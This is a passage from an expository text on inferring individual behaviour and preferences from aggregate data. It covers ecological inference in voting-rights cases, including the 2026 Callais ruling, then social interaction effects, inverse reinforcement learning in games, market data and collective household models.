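Adding covariates improved accuracy only modestly here, to about that of King's method. One reason is that most of the covariates described whole counties rather than precincts. A more basic problem is that the rate of ticket splitting depends on the precinct's partisan mix, and controlling for that mix would leave nothing to compare.

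The most accurate method was one the Danish political scientist Søren Thomsen proposed in 1987. It assumes each voter has an underlying leaning in each of two contests, and estimates how strongly those leanings are correlated. Kuriwaki and McCartan found that it tends to do well when the true rates are small. But it handles only two groups and two outcomes, gives no estimates for single precincts, and still underestimated ticket splitting.

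Even an estimate with covariates can get the direction wrong. For the 1968 Wallace vote, Kuriwaki and McCartan applied the doubly robust estimator to counties in eleven southern states, controlling for state, farming, education and income. The estimator put white support for Wallace about 10 points lower than support among everyone else.

### The dispute over King's method

Comparisons with known answers were central to an argument about King's method in the late 1990s. King devoted a whole part of his 1997 book to verification, applying the method to datasets where he knew the individual answers, including voter registration by race in southern states and poverty by sex in South Carolina. He presented the results as evidence that the method works in practice, even when some of its assumptions fail.

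In 1998, Freedman, Klein and two other statisticians reviewed the book in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. They agreed that the method should work when its assumptions hold and that it may work when they don't. But when they tried it on other data with known answers, they found cases where it was seriously wrong. King had also proposed diagnostic checks to warn users of trouble. In some of the reviewers' examples, the data passed the checks but the estimates were still far off. In others, the checks indicated a problem even though the reviewers had generated the data from King's own model. If the checks are unreliable, a user with new data can't tell whether the estimates are accurate.

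King replied in the same journal in 1999. He argued that the reviewers had misunderstood his approach and misrepresented their own results, and complained that they had refused to share their data and software. His book had also described extensions to the basic model, such as covariates, and had urged researchers to use what they know about the places they study. On that view, an error from the basic model does not show that a careful analyst would have made the same error.

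The recent tests support the reviewers' main point. In North Carolina, King's basic model was wrong by 18 points on the gap between Black and white voters and by more than 50 on Hispanic voters, and both estimates had small standard errors. But the tests did not include King's model with covariates, so they don't test his defence. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* still cites the 1998 review's complaint that users of ecological inference rarely state their assumptions, which are often extremely strong.

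King's method has a better record on estimates for single precincts, which were a large part of its original appeal. Kuriwaki and McCartan cite a 2015 study by Justin de Benedictis-Kessner that used voter files from five states. Goodman's regression was off by more than 68 points on average when estimating the share of Democrats in a precinct's racial groups. Replacing its impossible values with the nearest possible ones cut the average error to 25 points, and King's method and that of Rosen and colleagues were off by around 15. Keeping estimates within their possible range helps a great deal, though a 15-point error is still large.

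### Racial bloc voting in court

US courts have relied on these estimates for forty years. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act prohibits voting rules that discriminate by race. In 1980 the Supreme Court read it as covering only intentional discrimination. Congress amended it in 1982 to cover any rule that "results in" members of a racial group having less opportunity than others to elect the candidates they want.

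The Court first applied the amended law in *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), a challenge to legislative districts in North Carolina. It held that people who claim that a district map dilutes a minority's votes must first prove that

- the minority is large and geographically compact enough to be a majority in a reasonably drawn district,
- its members are politically cohesive, meaning that they mostly support the same candidates, and
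- the majority votes as a bloc, and so usually defeats those candidates.

They then had to show that the political process was not equally open to the minority under all the circumstances. Evidence on cohesion and bloc voting usually comes from ecological estimates.

The errors matter more for some groups than for others. In North Carolina, a court would probably reach the same conclusion about Black and white voters whether the gap between them was 54 points or 72. Kuriwaki and McCartan doubt that any missing covariate could reduce the gap to zero. Among Hispanic voters, about a third are Democrats and almost half belong to no party. An expert who used King's method would report that they are a cohesive group and 86 percent Democratic, while one who used Goodman's regression would report that hardly any are Democrats.

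Kuriwaki and McCartan think the court rulings of the 1980s also discouraged researchers from using covariates. The legal question was whether voters were polarised by race, whatever the reason. Some scholars concluded that controlling for a covariate such as income would wrongly explain away polarisation that counts legally. Kuriwaki and McCartan's estimator keeps any part of the difference between groups that is due to income, because it averages over the places where each group's members live.

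### The ruling that requires a control for party

In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided on 29 April 2026, the US Supreme Court changed what the evidence has to show. About a third of Louisiana's population is Black, and the state had drawn one majority-Black congressional district out of six. After a federal judge found that this probably violated Section 2, the state drew a second. Other voters then challenged the new map as an unconstitutional use of race. The Court agreed with them, six to three, and held that Section 2 had not required the second district.

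Under the new rule, evidence of racial bloc voting must control for party. The challengers to the original map had shown that Black and white voters consistently supported different candidates. According to the dissent, the evidence indicated that as few as 12 percent of white voters would support Black voters' preferred candidates in statewide contests. The majority found this insufficient because the analysis did not account for partisan preferences.

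Justice Alito's majority opinion starts from the Fifteenth Amendment, which Section 2 enforces and which bars only intentional racial discrimination. He concluded that a map violates Section 2 only when the evidence supports a strong inference that the state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. The Court had ruled in 2019 that federal courts can't hear claims that a map unfairly favours a party, so Alito treated partisan advantage as a permissible aim. In a state where most Black voters are Democrats, a map that favours Republicans will hurt Black voters even if the people who drew it ignored race. He therefore wrote that "simply pointing to inter-party racial polarization proves nothing".

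He contrasted this with the facts of *Gingles*. Democrats dominated the part of North Carolina at issue, and in their primaries an overwhelming majority of white voters did not vote for any Black candidate. Party could not explain this, because the voters were all choosing among Democrats.

The ruling also changed the other requirements. Challengers must now draw an alternative map without using race, and that map must meet the state's political goals as well as the state's own map does. Courts must also focus on present-day intentional discrimination. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) describes this as a more stringent standard for challengers.

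Justice Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, objected that Congress had amended Section 2 so that challengers would not have to prove intent. She argued that racial groups in most places express their different preferences by voting for different parties, so controlling for party removes the polarised preferences that the analysis is supposed to measure. She also disputed the majority's history, noting that witnesses had told Congress in 1982 about the growing correlation between race and party. The majority denied requiring proof of intent and said that challengers need only show circumstances that strongly suggest it.

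### A different question

Controlling for party can reduce a large racial gap in voting to zero. Suppose a district has 30 Black voters, of whom 27 are Democrats, and 70 white voters, of whom 14 are Democrats. Everyone votes for their own party's candidate. The Democrat wins the votes of 90 percent of Black voters and 20 percent of white voters, a 70-point gap, and loses by 41 votes to 59. Within each party, however, the gap is zero, because all Black and white Democrats vote for her and no Black or white Republicans do.

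In general, a group's support for a candidate depends on how its members in each party vote and on how many of them belong to each party. If $V$ is 1 for a vote for the candidate and 0 otherwise, $r$ is a racial group and $p$ is a party, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid r]=\sum_p \mathbb{E}[V\mid r,p]\,\Pr(p\mid r).$$

Controlling for party compares how the groups behave within the same party, $\mathbb{E}[V\mid r,p]$. It leaves out differences in the groups' mixes of parties, $\Pr(p\mid r)$, which account for the whole gap in the example. An analyst who controlled for party and then averaged over each group's own mix of parties, as Kuriwaki and McCartan do with places, would recover the 70-point gap.

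Both 70 and zero are correct, but they measure different things. The first shows whether the groups want different candidates, which is what an observer needs to know to learn group preferences. It also helps explain why the candidate whom Black voters prefer keeps losing. The second shows whether race still predicts someone's vote once we know their party. If people choose a party partly because of its position on issues that affect their racial group, controlling for party removes some of the preference that the observer is trying to measure. The trial judge in Louisiana noted that the Democratic Party discussed issues that appealed to Black voters. The majority thought this weakened the case for intentional discrimination, because it showed how closely race and politics were connected.

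The majority has a reason to ask the second question, since it wants to know whether partisan aims could explain the map, but the answer is only indirect evidence about the people who drew it. Legislators could deliberately weaken Black voters because of their race even where all Democrats vote alike, and they could draw a purely partisan map where Black and white Democrats disagree.

The second question is also harder to answer from precinct totals, because it requires separate estimates for each combination of race and party. Black Republicans are only about 0.6 percent of North Carolina's registered voters, far fewer than the Hispanic voters for whom the estimates ranged from 8 to 86 percent. Primary elections make it easier to compare voters within a party, but primary voters may not be typical of the party's supporters.

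### The first months after *Callais*

States began redrawing their maps almost immediately. Pamela Karlan, a Stanford law professor and a critic of the ruling, reported in Just Security's *Bang, Bang, Bang* (2026) that by early June Louisiana had eliminated its second majority-Black district, and Alabama and Tennessee had also adopted new plans for the autumn elections.

In the Alabama case, a lower court tried to separate race from party, although the dispute was about the legislature's purpose rather than a statistical analysis of votes. A panel of three federal judges had found that the state's 2023 map intentionally diluted Black votes, and had rejected the argument that the legislature's goals were partisan. The Supreme Court told the panel to reconsider in light of *Callais*. The judges reviewed the record again and reached the same conclusion. They cited, among other evidence, the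 legislature's official findings, which described the French and Spanish heritage of the mostly white Gulf Coast but did not discuss the majority-Black community of the Black Belt. On 2 June, the Supreme Court allowed Alabama to use the map in the 2026 election, again by six votes to three.

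## When people's choices depend on each other

Even a perfect ecological estimate only describes how each group behaved. Suppose an observer knew exactly how many engineers and accountants on every floor leave their blinds open. Those counts might still not reveal individual preferences, because people may respond to the blinds around them. An accountant who keeps hers closed among accountants might open them among engineers, so a preference inferred from her behaviour on one floor may not hold on another.

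### How mild preferences can divide an office

In the early 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling studied what happens when people leave a neighbourhood once their own group's share of it falls below some threshold. Suppose an office has two floors, each with 50 engineers (group A) and 50 accountants (group B). On each floor, ten members of each group want their own group to make up at least 50 percent of the floor, ten want at least 45 percent, ten at least 40, ten at least 35 and ten at least 30. Nobody requires a majority, and four in five would accept being in a minority. Nobody moves while the floors are evenly split.

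Now an accountant on the lower floor who would be content with 30 percent swaps desks with an engineer upstairs who has the same threshold. This reduces accountants to 49 percent of the lower floor, so the ten who want at least half swap desks with the ten engineers upstairs who also want at least half. In each later round, everyone whose threshold is no longer met moves in the same way.

| | Lower floor: A, B | Upper floor: A, B |
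|---|---|---|
| Start | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| After the first swap | 51, 49 | 49, 51 |
| Round 1 | 61, 39 | 39, 61 |
| Round 2 | 81, 19 | 19, 81 |
| Round 3 | 100, 0 | 0, 100 |

All 200 people were content with the even split, and it could have been everyone's favourite arrangement. Yet an observer who arrived after round 3 might well conclude that engineers and accountants can't stand each other. Nobody would move from the even split or from complete separation, so both are consistent with the same preferences, and a single desk swap determined which one the observer found.

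These thresholds make the office unusually fragile. If everyone had been content with 30 percent, the swap would have changed nothing. But the separated floors show only that nobody wants to be the first to move to the other floor, not how strong anyone's preferences are. Even people who would be delighted if half of each floor moved together would not want to go first.

### The reflection problem

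An observer who records how long each person's blind is open on many floors will usually find that people behave like those around them, but imitation is only one possible reason. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, called the difficulty of telling these reasons apart the *reflection problem*, and published an extended version of the paper in 1993. A person and her mirror image move together, so someone who saw only the movements could not tell which was following the other.

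Let $y_i$ be the number of hours a day that person $i$'s blind is open, and let $z_i$ be 1 if she is an accountant and 0 if she is an engineer. Let $\bar y$ and $\bar z$ be the averages on her floor, so that $\bar z$ is the accountants' share. A linear model of her behaviour is

$$y_i=\alpha+\beta\bar y+\delta\bar z+\gamma z_i+u_i.$$

Here $\beta$ measures imitation, and $\gamma$ is the difference between an accountant and an engineer on the same floor. $\delta$ is the effect of having accountants around, whatever they do with their own blinds. Everything else about the person goes into $u_i$, which averages zero on each floor.

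The difficulty is that $\bar y$ is the average of the very choices the equation is meant to explain. Averaging both sides over a floor and solving for $\bar y$ gives

$$\bar y=\frac{\alpha+(\gamma+\delta)\bar z}{1-\beta}.$$

Putting this back into the first equation gives

$$y_i=\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}+\gamma z_i+\frac{\beta\gamma+\delta}{1-\beta}\,\bar z+u_i.$$

With enough data the observer can estimate the constant, $\gamma$ and the number that multiplies $\bar z$. That makes three numbers for four unknowns.

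Suppose the estimates give $y_i=6-2z_i-2\bar z$. People may copy each other with strength $\beta=0.5$, with accountants having no other effect on their neighbours ($\delta=0$). Or nobody may copy anybody ($\beta=0$) and $\delta=-2$, perhaps because accountants ask the people near them to keep the light out. The data could also look the same if the firm tends to put accountants on sunny floors, where everyone closes the blinds. If a manager persuaded each person to add an hour, the average would rise by two hours if people copy each other, because everyone would also respond to everyone else's extra hour, but by only one hour if they don't.

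In the copying case, an accountant opens her blind for about four hours a day on a floor of engineers and for two on a floor of accountants. Neither figure is what she would choose regardless of who works around her. Copying also violates coarsening at random, because each group's rate now depends on the floor's mix. The floor averages follow the line $6-4\bar z$, so Goodman's regression gives six hours for engineers and two for accountants. That gap of four hours is twice the difference between the groups on any one floor. Copying could therefore have produced the exaggerated gaps in the North Carolina test, but people choosing to live near others like themselves would produce them too.

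If the observer can rule out $\delta$ and any effect of sunny floors in advance, as Manski does in his 1991 equation, the estimates above imply that $\beta=0.5$. This works only if the mix varies between floors and both groups share at least some of them. If every floor had the same share of accountants, $\bar z$ would not vary, and its effect could not be separated from the constant. If every floor had only one group, $z_i$ and $\bar z$ would be the same number, and the observer would learn only their combined effect. Schelling's three rounds leave the office sorted in this way, so data from the sorted office cannot separate the two effects.

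The observer also has to know whom people copy. In Manski's example, a researcher knows each student's ability and ethnicity. If she assumes that students follow others of the same ability and ethnicity, the data will fit a model in which achievement comes entirely from imitation. If she assumes that they follow their ethnic group as a whole, and that ability and ethnicity also affect achievement directly, the same data will fit a model with no imitation. Manski thought this was why economists and sociologists could keep holding opposite views about social influence.

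Cohen-Cole (2004) argues that the reflection problem arises only in models with one reference group. If people respond to several groups at once, such as their own floor and the floor above, an observer can use the additional group averages to separate the effects. The observer would still need to know which groups matter to whom.

### What one equilibrium leaves open

People also choose based on what they expect others to do. British drivers keep left because other British drivers do, so their behaviour isn't evidence that they like the left side of the road. It is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. Researchers use *multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning* to try to infer each person's rewards from such behaviour.

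Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the stag hunt to show how little one equilibrium reveals. Two hunters each decide whether to go after a stag or a hare. In their numerical version, each gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and nothing if they choose differently. An observer who sees both hunting stag learns that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. That is one inequality for each hunter, and it involves only two of that hunter's four payoffs. The other two could be anything. Freihaut and Ramponi give two other games that fit the observation equally well:

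| One hunter's payoff | True game | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| She hunts stag, the other hare | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| She hunts hare, the other stag | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both hunt hare | 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Equilibria without randomising | both stag; both hare | both stag | both stag; one of each |

The differences matter once something changes. If one hunter gave up on stags, for example, the other would give up too in the true game but keep hunting them in both alternatives. This ambiguity adds to the one that already affects rewards inferred from a single person's behaviour. An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, respond by trying to infer the shared rules that turn everyone's actions into payoffs, rather than trying to infer each person's private reward.

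### What noisy choices add

Freihaut and Ramponi's remedy is *entropy regularization*, which assumes that people give up some reward in order to keep their choices partly random. The result is the Boltzmann model from the vase room, except that the value of an option now depends on how often the other person picks each of hers. If the other hunter chooses $b$ with probability $\nu(b)$, this hunter chooses $a$ with probability

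$$\mu(a)=\frac{\exp\big(\eta\sum_b \nu(b)R(a,b)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\eta\sum_b \nu(b)R(a',b)\big)},$$

where $R$ is her payoff and $\eta$ is her rationality parameter. Both hunters now sometimes hunt hare, and how rarely they do so is evidence of how much worse they expect it to be.

In Freihaut and Ramponi's example the hunters have the same payoffs but different rationality parameters, 0.5 and 1, and they hunt stag 78 and 89 percent of the time. Let $g$ be what a hunter gains by choosing stag over hare when the other hunts stag, and $h$ what she gains by choosing hare over stag when the other hunts hare. The choice formula gives one equation for each hunter:

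$$0.5\,(0.89g-0.11h)=\ln\frac{0.78}{0.22},\qquad 0.78g-0.22h=\ln\frac{0.89}{0.11}.$$

The solution is $g\approx3$ and $h\approx1$, which matches the true game and rules out both alternatives. But the observer had to know the two rationality parameters and that the hunters had identical payoffs. The parameters also had to differ, because two equally noisy hunters who behaved alike would have supplied the same equation twice.

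Even then, the observer can't tell which equilibrium the hunters prefer. If we subtract 3 from both payoffs each hunter can get when the other hunts stag, $g$, $h$ and all behaviour stay the same, but hunting stag together is now worth 0, less than the 1 they get from hunting hare together. Choices reveal what a person gains from her own actions, given what others do, but not how much she likes or dislikes what others do.

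Freihaut and Ramponi adopt noise partly because it leaves only one equilibrium, but in this game that requires enough noise. With rationality parameters of 5, both hunters can choose stag more than 99 percent of the time in one equilibrium and hare more than 99 percent of the time in another.

In general, the formula recovers only a person's average reward for each action, weighted by how often others take each of theirs. Freihaut and Ramponi show that the full reward can be recovered, up to a constant, in a zero-sum game where it is a sum of one part for each player's action, $R(a,b)=R(a)+R(b)$. But then the immediate gain from switching actions does not depend on what the other player does, which removes much of the interdependence that made the problem hard. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, give other conditions under which noisy play in a zero-sum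 game determines the reward.

### Watching people respond to change

Averages are less of an obstacle if the other side's behaviour varies. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds, such as rangers who plan patrols and poachers who decide where to hunt. They prove that in some games, watching the response to one fixed policy is never enough to guarantee a good plan, even with unlimited data. For example, two poachers with different aims may respond identically to the usual patrol but differently to a new one.

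Their algorithm therefore keeps changing the patrol, each time choosing the one likely to draw the most informative response from the poachers. The loss from planning with the inferred reward then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, and they prove that no method can improve on that rate. In a simulated anti-poaching task, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative tested. The guarantee assumes that the rangers know how noisily the poachers choose and which features of a site matter to them.

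The same problem arises when companies compete. Suppose a rival is present in a market 95 percent of the time, and a firm must decide whether to enter without knowing if the rival is there. A firm that would earn 1 either way has expected earnings of 1, and so does a firm that would earn 0 with the rival there and 20 without it. Both firms enter equally often, although the rival affects only the second firm's earnings.

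Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, work out how many different patterns of rival behaviour an observer needs to see. With $M$ possible market conditions, $B$ possible rival actions and no restrictions on payoffs, the minimum is

$$\left\lceil\frac{MB-1}{M-1}\right\rceil,$$

which is three when there are two of each. The observer must also see at least two different ways in which today's actions affect tomorrow's market.

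Meeting the minimum for identification may achieve very little. Rivals who enter with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 count as three patterns, so the payoffs are point identified, but the probabilities differ so little that estimating the payoffs would take an enormous sample. In the most favourable case, estimating them equally precisely with a tenth of the variation takes about a hundred times as much data. Liu and Lin studied 241 US airline routes on which both American and Southwest appear, and found Southwest active in 95.4 percent of the quarterly observations. Even for the best-measured effect that depended on Southwest, the interval was about six times as wide as the whole range of observed behaviour. Narrowing it to that range would take roughly 35 times as much data.

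### Large populations

Nobody can track how each of a million drivers reacts to all the others. A *mean-field game* simplifies the problem by letting each person respond only to the *mean field*, which is how the population is spread over the possible states. The standard version treats people as identical and assumes that each is too small to affect the mean field. In equilibrium, everyone does what is best for herself given the mean field, and their combined behavior produces that same mean field.

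Researchers have tried to infer two kinds of reward from such populations. A population-level reward scores the crowd's behavior as a whole and equals the average of its members' rewards. An individual-level reward scores one person's situation and actions, given the crowd around her. An earlier method inferred the population-level reward by treating the crowd as a single decision-maker. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, show that this approach is valid only if people fully cooperate.

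A standard traffic example shows how large the error can be. One hundred commuters choose between a long road that always takes 60 minutes and a short one that takes 0.6 minutes for every car on it. If all 100 take the short road, the trip lasts 60 minutes and nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. A planner minimising the average time would send half of them each way, which would cut the average to 45 minutes. Suppose an observer assumes that the crowd is minimising its average burden, and explains the empty long road by a dislike of it. The observer must then conclude that an hour on that road feels like at least two. But commuters who only want to get to work quickly would make the same choice without any such dislike.

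Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on five simulated models, each with 100 agents whose true reward they knew. In the three non-cooperative models, which covered investment in product quality, the spread of malware and rock-paper-scissors, their individual-level method came close to the behaviour that the true reward would produce, while the population-level method was further off. In the two cooperative models both did well, but the individual-level method needed fewer rounds of play because each round supplied 100 individual records instead of one record of the whole population.

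The better method needs a record of what individuals did at each step, which someone who sees only the final state doesn't have. It also assumes that everyone has the same reward, so it can't reveal a minority with different tastes.

Many people are neither entirely selfish nor entirely cooperative. In *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level in Mixed-Individual Mean Field Games*, Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi (2026) infer how much people consider their own effect on the crowd and how burdensome they find effort. In general, these are easy to confuse. If all the commuters take the short road, they may be selfish, or they may be considerate but hate the long one. In the researchers' model, however, the cost functions and the way people's situations change have a known mathematical form, and knowing the equilibrium strategy exactly is enough to determine both numbers. In a simulation of 100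 people, they used individual records to recover values close to the true ones. They credit the result to the structure they assumed, and leave to future work populations with mixed preferences and observers who have only aggregate data.

Full cooperation does not guarantee a unique answer either. *Inverse reinforcement learning for indefinite mean-field social optimization with multiplicative noise* (Cao, Li and Wang, 2026) infers the shared costs of a population known to cooperate, and finds that different sets of costs lead to the same behaviour.

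### What market prices reveal

In a market, what one person can afford depends on prices that everyone else's buying and selling helped to set. Economists call the goods a person starts with her *endowment*. *Excess demand* is the total that people want at given prices minus the total they own, and it is zero at the market price.

Economic theory puts fairly strict limits on how a single rational consumer responds to prices and income. In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein asked whether any of these limits survive when we add many consumers together. The answer, which he, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu established, is that almost none do. Let $Z(p)$ be any continuous function of the prices $p$ that satisfies

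$$Z(tp)=Z(p)\ \text{for every } t>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad p\cdot Z(p)=0.$$

The left-hand condition means that doubling all prices leaves excess demand unchanged, and the right-hand one means that people's spending matches the value of what they own. By the Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem, as long as relative prices stay away from zero, there is an economy of rational consumers with ordinary preferences whose excess demand is exactly $Z$, and it needs no more consumers than goods. This is possible because a higher wheat price makes wheat farmers richer as well as making wheat more expensive, so with the right mix of farmers and buyers, total demand can rise or fall in almost any pattern.

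Many economists concluded that market data could not test theories of individual behaviour, let alone reveal individual preferences. Kenneth Arrow wrote that "in the aggregate, the hypothesis of rational behavior has in general no implications". Chiappori, Ekeland and colleagues considered this conclusion too pessimistic in *Testable implications of general equilibrium theory* (2002; journal version 2004). They pointed out that nobody observes excess demand at prices where the market does not clear, but an observer might see how the market price changes when people's endowments change.

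Suppose one more sack of wheat goes to a farmer on one occasion and to a baker on another. The supply of wheat rises by the same amount each time, so if prices respond differently, the two must spend their extra wealth differently. Let $\omega_n$ be person $n$'s endowment, $\pi$ the equilibrium prices as a function of everyone's endowments, and $\theta_n$ the extra amount of each good that she buys when her wealth rises by one unit. Because excess demand has to stay at zero,

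$$D_pZ\;D_{\omega_n}\pi=I-\theta_n\pi^{\top}.$$

The right side is the extra supply ($I$) minus the extra demand from the person who is now richer. The left side is the effect of the price changes that restore balance. $D$ stands for the rate of change with respect to the variable below it. Chiappori and colleagues prove that the observed price function determines every $\theta_n$. They then use the limits on how a rational person's demand can respond to prices to recover her complete demand from $\theta_n$, and her preferences from that demand.

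Preferences can be recovered in most economies. With three or more goods, the way people spend additional wealth has to change as they get richer, and the change has to differ between at least two goods. Recovery fails if each person divides her budget in the same proportions whether she is rich or poor. The observer also has to know exactly how prices respond to small changes in each person's endowment, so the result shows that preferences can be identified but doesn't provide a practical way to estimate them.

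Recovering preferences from prices requires knowing what each person owned before trading, though not what each person bought. Chiappori and colleagues also considered an observer who knows only the total amount of each good, not how it is divided among people. If there are at least as many people as goods, essentially any smooth relationship between those totals and prices near a given point fits some economy of rational people, given a suitable rule for dividing the goods.

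## Separating what people want from how much influence they have

In a market, an observer can sometimes look up what each person owned before trading and use that to work out whose demand moved the price. Most joint outcomes have no comparable record of each person's influence. For example, nobody records how much say each person in an office has over the thermostat, so anyone trying to learn their preferences from the setting must also work out how much influence each of them has.

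### One temperature, many explanations

Suppose everyone in group A wants the floor at $a$ degrees, everyone in group B wants it at $b$, and the setting $s$ is a weighted average:

$$s=(1-w)\,a+w\,b.$$

Here $w$ is group B's *influence weight*, which measures how strongly the group's preferences affect the joint outcome. The observer knows that $s$ is 22 but doesn't know $a$, $b$ or $w$. Every row below fits the reading exactly.

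| Group A wants | Group B wants | Group B's influence weight |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 24 | 1/3 |
| 21.8 | 23.8 | 1/10 |
| 22 | anything | 0 |
| anything | 22 | 1 |
| 22 | 22 | anything |

If the accountants (group B) have a tenth of the influence, every person on the floor counts equally, because accountants make up a tenth of the floor. If they have a third of the influence, each accountant counts four and a half times as much as each engineer.

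An observer who knew what both groups wanted could solve for the weight:

$$w=\frac{s-a}{b-a}.$$

With $a=21$ and $b=24$, this gives one third. If both groups want 22, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the setting contains no information about influence.

Treating the thermostat setting as a weighted average of people's ideal temperatures is itself an assumption. If the floor voted by majority, group A's 90 members would get the temperature they want. A weighted average results if someone sets the dial to minimise total weighted discomfort, and each person's discomfort grows with the square of the distance from her ideal temperature. But then doubling how much group B minds the cold changes the setting exactly as much as doubling group B's influence over the dial. The weight combines the strength of people's feelings with their power, and the setting alone isn't enough to separate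 the two.

### A household as two people

Economists have made the most progress on this problem by studying households. They traditionally used a *unitary model*, which treats a household as one person with one utility function. Chiappori (1988), in *Rational Household Labor Supply*, proposed treating it instead as two people who have their own preferences and make efficient decisions together. This became known as the *collective model*.

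A decision is efficient (or Pareto efficient) if the couple could not have afforded an alternative that would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. When utility functions have the usual curved shape, this is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of the two people's utilities:

$$\max_x\;\mu\,U_1(x)+(1-\mu)\,U_2(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad p^{\top}x=y.$$

The household buys the goods $x$ at prices $p$ with income $y$, and $\mu$ is the first person's influence weight. The weight may depend on prices, income and anything else that affects the couple's relative power. If it never changes, the household behaves like a single person. If it is always 1, the first person is a dictator, which the efficiency assumption allows because it rules out waste but not unfairness.

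Efficiency is plausible for couples who know each other well and deal with each other every day, but it can fail. In Burkina Faso, the economist Christopher Udry found that families put less labour and fertiliser into plots farmed by women than into similar plots farmed by men. The families could have grown more by dividing the same labour and fertiliser differently between the plots.

The collective model can be tested because it restricts how a household can respond to price changes. If a single consumer receives just enough extra money to make up for each price rise, a small rise in the price of tea changes how much coffee she buys by exactly as much as an equal rise in the price of coffee changes how much tea she buys. A couple can violate this symmetry because a price change may also shift influence from one person to the other. But a single number describes the balance of influence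 between two people, so the violations can take only a limited form, which Browning and Chiappori (1998) derived in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*.

Chiappori and Ekeland (2011) report in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics* that several studies have rejected symmetry for families of more than one person but not for people living alone, and have not rejected the weaker condition for couples. The weaker condition can be tested only if there are more goods than people. Testing it on the spending of an office of 100 people would require data on more than 100 goods.

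### How spending can reveal both tastes and influence

Suppose Ruth and Sam spend their income on four things. Only Ruth takes piano lessons and only Sam goes fishing, but they both want heating and food. If they each have a logarithmic utility function, each would spend a fixed share of the budget on each item if deciding alone. The household's shares are weighted averages of those individual shares, like the thermostat setting.

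| Share of budget | Ruth's ideal | Sam's ideal | Household if Ruth's weight is 0.4 | Household if Ruth's weight is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano lessons | 30% | 0% | 12% | 18% |
| Fishing | 0% | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| Heating | 20% | 30% | 26% | 24% |
| Food | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The observer sees only what the household spends. At first, 12 percent goes to piano lessons. Ruth might have a weight of 0.4 and want to spend 30 percent, or a weight of 0.8 and want to spend 15 percent. Any weight from 0.12 to 0.88 fits all four spending shares.

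Then a new divorce law improves Ruth's position if she were to leave Sam, which gives her more say while they are together. Spending on piano lessons rises by half, from 12 to 18 percent. Only Ruth cares about the piano, so if her tastes haven't changed, her weight must have risen by half. Spending on fishing falls by a third, so Sam's weight must have fallen by a third. Since the two weights always add up to 1, Ruth's old weight $\mu$ and new weight $\mu'$ satisfy

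$$\mu'=1.5\,\mu,\qquad 1-\mu'=\tfrac{2}{3}(1-\mu).$$

The only solution is 0.4 before the law and 0.6 after it. The shares they would like to spend are therefore 12 / 0.4 = 30 percent on the piano for Ruth and 12 / 0.6 = 20 percent on fishing for Sam. The observer can then use the two heating figures to find how much each values heating. The food figures can't help find the weights, because Ruth and Sam agree about food and its share stays at 50 percent whoever has more say.

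Piano lessons and fishing are *exclusive goods*, meaning that only one member of the household consumes each. The divorce law is a *distribution factor*, which shifts influence without changing anyone's tastes or the household's budget. The example simplifies one from Chiappori and Ekeland's (2009) *Supplement*, where the weight also varies with income. They show that exclusive goods are not enough if the weight is constant. An observer who watched Ruth and Sam for decades under the old law would see only the same four shares.

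### What the household method can recover

The same reasoning works without logarithms. Chiappori and Ekeland (2009), in *The Microeconomics of Efficient Group Behavior*, prove that many combinations of preferences and weights generally fit the same household behaviour. But if each member has at least one good that they do not consume, the behaviour nearly always determines everything that matters for judging each member's welfare. The observer must know exactly how the household's purchases respond to prices and income, and which goods each member does not consume.

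How much the observer can recover this way depends on the goods. If the household shares everything it buys, the way it shares heating, she can recover each person's full ranking of the options. She can also recover the weights once she chooses a numerical scale for each person's utility.

If people consume goods separately, as with food, an observer cannot tell exactly how much money each person gets. *The Micro Economics of Group Behavior* (Chiappori and Ekeland, 2005) explains that each person's share can be worked out only up to an unknown amount that depends on the prices of the non-exclusive goods. The observer can still tell whether a given change in prices, income or a distribution factor makes each person better or worse off, because the unknown amount doesn't affect the answer.

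Suppose a government subsidises schooling and pays for it by taxing household income. Whether Ruth gains depends partly on how much she cares about schooling compared with how much Sam does. If their weights are constant, some models that fit their spending perfectly imply that she gains, and others imply that she loses. With exclusive goods and changing weights, the data can be enough to determine whether she gains.

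Spending data can't show that Sam has more power than Ruth, because multiplying all of Ruth's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten predicts the same spending. A weight of 0.4 for Ruth and 0.6 for Sam therefore isn't evidence that Sam dominates. But if the observer keeps the same utility scale throughout, a rise in Ruth's weight means that she is getting more of what she wants.

Separating preferences from influence in an office would require similar evidence. If the floor shared a budget for equipment, including some items that only engineers use and others that only accountants use, an observer could watch how spending changed when an accountant became office manager. The thermostat alone would not be enough, because no part of it is used by only one group.

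### A test on American couples

In *Collective Labor Supply and Welfare* (1992), Chiappori applied the model to working hours. Each person's free time is an exclusive good if we assume people may care about their partner's overall wellbeing but not about how the partner spends time and money. An efficient couple then behaves as if the partners first divide their unearned income (such as interest and rent) and then each choose their own hours. Economists call the way they divide this income the *sharing rule*.

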